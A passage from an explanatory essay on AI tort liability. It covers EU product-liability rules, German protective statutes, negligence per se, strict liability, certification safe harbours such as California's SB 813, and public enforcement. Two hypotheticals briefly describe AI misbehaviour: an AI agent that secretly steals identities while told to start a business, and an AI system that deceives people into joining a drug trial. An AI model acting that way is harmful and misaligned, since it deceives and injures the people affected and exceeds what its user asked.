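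For medical AI the gap is almost 20 months, a year of which is due to the omnibus. During that time the high-risk duties do not yet apply, so a patient cannot use a breach of them to obtain the presumption of a defect. She can still rely on the mandatory safety requirements in the EU's medical-device rules. The delay matters more for systems not covered by a comparable safety law. In such a case the claimant could cite the postponed duties as evidence of the safety people are entitled to expect, but the manufacturer would reply that legislators deliberately gave it more time.

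Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sells a single unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Scan-reading software first sold in July 2028 could therefore injure someone in 2030 without any breach of those requirements. The omnibus also moved AI in machinery into separate machinery legislation, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements there by 2 August 2028.

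Member states must also write the revised directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some will be late:

- The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new rules will apply to apps, software and AI from 9 December.
- In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would start on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).
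- Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

A claimant can lose the benefit of the new presumptions if her country is late in implementing the directive, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Austria acts, a claimant there must rely on the existing product liability statute, which courts will interpret in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. She could also try to sue the state for her loss.

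### Protective statutes in German law

The revised directive leaves national fault-based claims intact, and in Germany a breach of the AI Act might support one. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code requires anyone who culpably breaches a statute intended to protect another person, which German lawyers call a protective statute, to compensate that person for the resulting damage.

Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* sets out the test used by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. At least one purpose of the rule must be to protect individuals against harm to a specific legal interest, and a claim for damages must fit the wider system of liability. A law that mainly protects the public can therefore meet this test if it also protects individuals. The objection that prevailed in the Kansas fireworks case would thus carry less weight in Germany.

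Section 823(2) also does more than negligence per se. It creates the claim itself, so the claimant does not have to show a separate duty of care, which was missing in *Denson*. It can also cover purely financial loss, which the general negligence rule in section 823(1) usually does not.

Because the AI Act is EU law, a German court must also consider how the EU's Court of Justice decides whether EU rules protect individuals. The leading case is *QB v Mercedes-Benz* (C-100/21, March 2023). The buyer of a used diesel car complained that its software reduced exhaust cleaning in cool weather. German courts had treated the EU's vehicle-approval rules as protecting only public interests such as clean air and road safety.

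The Court of Justice disagreed. It reasoned that a carmaker has a direct link to the buyer because it must give the buyer a certificate stating that the car complies with EU rules. The buyer relies on the certificate to register, use and resell the car, and an illegal device puts all three in doubt. The Court concluded that the rules protected the individual buyer as well as the public, and that member states had to provide a right to compensation for damage caused by the device. The Federal Court of Justice then accepted claims under section 823(2), normally for between 5% and 15% of the purchase price.

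The Wolters Kluwer analysis applies this reasoning to two duties on providers of general-purpose models: to have a policy for respecting copyright holders who opt out of data mining, and to publish a summary of the training content. It argues that both duties protect an identifiable group, and that regulators are unlikely to catch every breach without private claims. It also sees a kind of direct link between a provider that ignores an opt-out and the copyright holder, but acknowledges that the Court of Justice has given no clear criteria for such a link.

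The argument is less certain for high-risk systems. A provider must draw up a declaration that its system complies with the Act, much as a carmaker certifies a car, but it keeps the declaration for the authorities. A patient or job applicant may never see it and has usually bought nothing from the provider. A defendant can also argue that the Act has its own fines and complaints procedure, and that EU legislators could have included a right to compensation, as they did in the GDPR.

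These objections are weaker for the safety requirements than for the Act's administrative duties. Article 85 gives a right to complain but expressly preserves other remedies, and the Commission assumed in its 2022 proposal that breaching an AI Act duty could be fault under national law. When the Commission withdrew the proposal, claimants lost the proposed help with evidence but not their underlying claims. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that the medical-device rules binding the private body that certified faulty breast implants were protective statutes. The patients had no dealings with that body, so a claim does not always depend on a purchase or certificate. There is no equivalent ruling on the AI Act yet.

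### A missed tumour and a rejected application

The patient with the missed tumour and a job applicant marked down by biased CV-sorting software would have very different claims in Germany, even if both providers had used poor training data. The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply to both systems.

| Route | Patient | Job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Available against the manufacturer, with a presumption of defect | Usually unavailable, because lost pay and discrimination are excluded |
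| Section 823(2) | Arguable, with proof of fault and causation | Arguable, including for lost pay, with proof of fault and causation |
| Other law | Contract or negligence claim against the hospital | Discrimination claim against the employer, and possibly a GDPR claim |

The patient should start with a product liability claim. If she shows that the training data did not meet the AI Act's quality rules, she has a strong argument that those rules were meant to prevent medical errors like the one that harmed her. Delayed treatment is also a typical result of software that misses tumours. The provider could reply that the tumour was invisible on the scan, or that her doctor would have missed it too. If the hospital had ignored the provider's instructions on human oversight, she would need a separate claim against it, because the product liability directive does not generally make users of a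 product liable.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped the applicant more, because a court could have presumed that the biased data lowered her ranking. She would still have had to prove that the lower ranking was why she did not get the job. Without that presumption, she must prove both in a claim against the software's provider under section 823(2), probably with evidence that only the provider and the employer hold.

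Her claim against the employer is easier. Under Germany's equal-treatment law, if she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. She can recover up to three months' pay for the discrimination itself, even if she would not have got the job anyway. If the software rejected her without human involvement, she may also have a claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, because the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions.

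## Whether AI statutes should set the standard of care

Even where courts can borrow an AI statute as the standard of care, scholars disagree about whether they should. Some want statutes to define careful conduct in private lawsuits. Others would make developers liable for harm even when they were careful, protect developers that meet an approved standard, or leave enforcement to public authorities. Most would combine two or more of these approaches.

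### Letting statutes define careful conduct

One argument for borrowing AI statutes is that juries are poorly placed to judge AI safety. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, point out that lay jurors must apply broad standards such as reasonable care to particular facts, which makes verdicts about a new technology hard to predict. An accident with victims in several states could put the same conduct before several juries under different rules. They think this uncertainty could make some developers too cautious and lead others to neglect the risk of being sued. They suggest, among other things, that legislators set minimum safety requirements for the most dangerous kinds of AI development. If a statute required a particular test, a jury could decide whether the developer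 had run it without deciding how much testing was enough.

Private lawsuits would also put more pressure on companies to obey AI statutes. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that adding damages to penalties raises the expected cost of a breach, which matters most when regulators struggle to detect it. They add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency.

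The main reply is that legislators may not know what to require. As an article in Lawfare observes, software experts have argued for years over what counts as reasonable development practice, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. A legislature can write a vague duty, which leaves the jury to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, or a specific one, which may require the wrong precaution. Under either kind of statute, the jury must still decide causation, which may be the harder technical question.

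deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a standard that is specific but does not list precautions. A company would file a record for each AI system it deploys, claiming that the system fails in less than, say, 5% of tasks across a declared mix of uses. An auditor would test the claim on a sample. With 400 tasks, the system would pass only if it failed 11 or fewer. The record would have an expiry date and name a fallback, such as human staff, to take over if monitoring raised an alarm. If regulation required these records, deVadoss argues, a company that kept its system running past the expiry date or after an alarm would be violating a filed duty, and negligence per se would apply. He compares the record to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which remains effective only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly.

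An ignored alarm would be a good basis for a lawsuit, because switching to the fallback would have stopped the system from acting. An expired record is much weaker evidence, because a system does not become dangerous on the day its record expires. The plaintiff would have to show that a new audit would have found the fault that hurt her.

An average failure rate can also hide a serious danger to a few people. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 15% of the time for a group that accounts for 1% of its tasks, and 2% of the time for everyone else. It passes the 400-task audit about 85% of the time. Companies could cheat by declaring an easier mix of uses than they face. When they did this in his simulations, systems too unreliable to certify passed about 46% of the time, compared with 0.2% when companies declared the mix honestly. He proposes a penalty for misstating the mix, which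 nearly eliminates the problem in the simulations, but he has not tested the scheme on a real system.

### Strict liability and precautions that no statute requires

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks reasonable care is too low a standard for AI developers, and his reasons apply equally to statutes that copy existing practice. In *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he argues that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask whether AI developers used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

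Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that regulators don't know about, and to keep looking as the technology changes, because the developer would pay for any harm those precautions could have prevented.

Several bills would move the law in this direction. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which covers cases where an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals strangers' identities. The model's developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen the theft. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety non-profit, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the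 absence of human control. Not having to prove the absence of human control would remove a difficulty in the payments-network example, where the case for using the frontier laws was weaker if a criminal had directed the attack.

Liability for actual harm cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging companies for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it, through punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss.

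Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial it is running, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the victims, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil accepts that this would need a change in the law, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and resist awards many times larger than the actual loss (here, 200 times). He also concedes that the scheme would fail if smaller accidents were unlikely to come before a catastrophe.

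Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage useful work, because developers would pay for all the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefit they create. Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, and that courts would find strict liability easier to apply than negligence because they would not have to decide what counts as careful AI development.

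Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence because it takes more account of benefits to other people. But he would change it to let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort. The identity-theft victims could then get their case heard without strict liability, and the developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

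Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and thinks no change to liability rules can fully solve this. In a 2024 article, he, van der Merwe and Anderljung suggested that strict liability might help, since a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less need for the company's internal warnings. That works for ordinary damages, but Weil's punitive damages would bring the problem back, because a jury estimating the chance of a catastrophe would want to see those warnings. A statute that requires developers to investigate and record risks deals with the problem more directly, and a court can treat failure to investigate as a breach.

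### Certification as a shield

Supporters of a safe harbour want to encourage companies to adopt precautions before lawsuits show what the law requires. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praises the safe harbour for giving developers predictability and rewarding cooperation.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has proposed a system in which governments authorise competing private bodies to check that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that passed would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he stresses that no general law exempts software from tort claims, so developers without such protection can still be sued.

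California considered a much broader shield in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. By the time it became law, the shield had gone:

| Version | Who approves the certifiers or auditors | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification is a defence to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Courts presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless contrary evidence overcomes the presumption |
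| January 2026 | New state commission | No protection |
| September 2026, as enacted | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Under the first version, private organisations would have certified AI models and applications, and the defence would have applied if the product was certified when the injury happened. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but uses it anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, her family could have sued neither the taxi company nor the developer. The committee thought companies would have a reason not to examine certified products too closely, since knowledge of a danger might later help to prove intent.

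The committee also doubted that the certifiers would stay independent. They would compete for the business of the companies they judged, which would tempt them to lower their standards. Each would audit its own independence, and the bill's worst penalty for a careless certifier was the loss of its status. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the shield was unnecessary, because a developer could already tell a jury that it had met a good standard.

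McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that covered only developers. The Senate's appropriations committee then held the bill in May 2025, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. When he revived it in January 2026, the provisions listed in *SB 813* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, included no protection from lawsuits. By the summer, the bill called for the commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

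The governor signed a simpler version on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, and no company has to hire one. An auditor may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor still has a reason to be lenient, since it hopes for repeat business, but a lenient audit now does less damage because a jury can discount it. The act also creates no liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard, which makes its standards a poor basis for negligence per se.

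SB 813 thus ended close to the ordinary rule that compliance is evidence of care. Other 2026 proposals would make outside checks compulsory. The Assembly committee reports that Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year, and that a draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits twice a year. A duty to have an audit is specific enough for a court to adopt as the standard of care, although causation would again be hard to prove.

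Treating compliance as a defense makes more sense when a regulator has already studied the question a jury would face. Geistfeld has made this argument for self-driving cars. If federal rules required pre-market testing as demanding as tort law, a manufacturer that complied would have met its duty for the car's general driving safety but would still be liable for malfunctions. He and Ramakrishnan now lead the American Law Institute's work on AI, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

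For frontier models, regulators do not yet have a comparable measure of safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped nuclear operators' liability, as a model for encouraging AI companies to seek certification. Weil rejects the comparison because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Van der Merwe and colleagues are open to conditional liability shields but fear that these shields would keep safety practices at whatever level the rules required. That risk is a strong reason not to offer a full shield while safety methods are immature.

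### Leaving enforcement to public authorities

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's AI acts. A single enforcer can interpret a statute consistently, concentrate on serious breaches and give a company time to correct a minor one. Private plaintiffs have no reason to show such restraint. The RAND primer notes that because litigation is costly and risky, developers will often settle a plausible claim before a verdict. Some will therefore pay for claims they might have defeated.

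In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply liability rules to AI consistently. He supports a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Weil answers that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state. But the RAND report predicts that states will disagree on an important question, whether a developer is liable when a criminal misuses its model.

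Barring courts from using AI statutes as the standard of care would not remove that disagreement, because people could still bring ordinary negligence claims. Only a law abolishing those claims would leave enforcement entirely to the state, and victims would then get nothing, since penalties normally go to the government. Public enforcement also depends on funding, and Colorado's legislature funded less than half of one post. But regulators can act before anyone is hurt, and can address harms, such as election interference, that seldom give any individual a claim.

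The best-known evidence comparing private with public enforcement comes from securities law, and it is mixed. *What Works in Securities Laws?* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2006) compared the laws of 49 countries, using answers from local lawyers. Countries whose laws required more disclosure and made it easier for investors to sue had larger stock markets, while the formal powers of regulators made little difference. *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (Jackson and Roe, 2009) instead measured public enforcement by regulators' budgets and staff. On that measure, public enforcement explained market development about as well as disclosure rules did, and better than private liability.

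Both studies found only correlations, and the size of a stock market is a very different measure from the number of people injured by AI. Investors also know when they have lost money, while someone whose bank details are stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. The lesson most likely to apply to AI is that a regulator's powers have little effect without the staff to use them.

### One harm under four rules

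An example with invented numbers shows how the four approaches affect a company's decisions. A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing a single harm of $200 million. A statute requires a test that costs $1 million and cuts the chance to 1%. A further step costs another $0.5 million and cuts the chance to 0.5%. No statute requires this step, and it works only on a model that has been tested.

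Without precautions, the expected harm is $4 million. With the test, the expected harm and the cost of the test add up to $3 million. With both precautions, the total is $2.5 million, so society is best off if the company takes both.

The table shows each rule applied by itself, assuming that the company minimises its own expected costs and can pay any judgment, and that victims can prove whatever the rule requires. Under both the safe harbour and negligence per se, a company that skips the test is liable for any harm that the test would have prevented.

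| Rule | What the company does | Its expected cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, imposed half the time | Nothing | $0.5 million | $4 million |
| Negligence per se | Test | $1 million | $3 million |
| Full safe harbour | Test | $1 million | $3 million |
| Strict liability | Test and further step | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

The last column leaves out the fine, which only moves money from the company to the state. The fine doesn't get the company to run the test, because skipping it costs an average of $0.5 million and running it costs $1 million. At the same odds of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $2 million to do so. Under negligence per se, the company runs the test because it would expect to pay $2 million in damages if it didn't. It has no reason to take the further step unless it also faces ordinary negligence claims.

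In practice, the company would usually face ordinary negligence claims, even where only the state can enforce the statute. A jury could find it careless to omit a further step that costs $0.5 million and prevents $1 million of expected harm. It could also find it careless to skip the test, without relying on the statute. If victims could prove all this easily, ordinary negligence would lead the company to take both precautions, and negligence per se would add nothing. Negligence per se helps victims because they need not prove that skipping the test was careless. The safe harbour leads to the same level of testing but blocks any claim about the further step.

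Causation makes the comparison less favourable to negligence per se. The test halves the risk, so there is a 50% chance that it would have prevented any particular accident, and civil courts normally require more than 50%. A victim would need evidence about her own case, such as logs showing that the model failed in a way the test looked for. If victims could prove causation in fewer than half of the accidents that the test would have prevented, the company would save money by skipping it. If the company also faced the fine, it would still run the test as long as victims could prove causation in more than a quarter of those accidents. Under strict liability, victims would only have to prove that the model caused the harm.

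No damages rule works well against a company that cannot pay. If the developer had only $50 million, strict liability would cost it at most $1 million on average even if it took no precautions, and running the test would save it only half the test's cost. The company would need at least $100 million at stake before the threat of damages alone made the test worthwhile. For this reason, Weil would require developers of dangerous models to carry liability insurance. An insurer that had to cover the full $200 million could charge less to a company that took both precautions.
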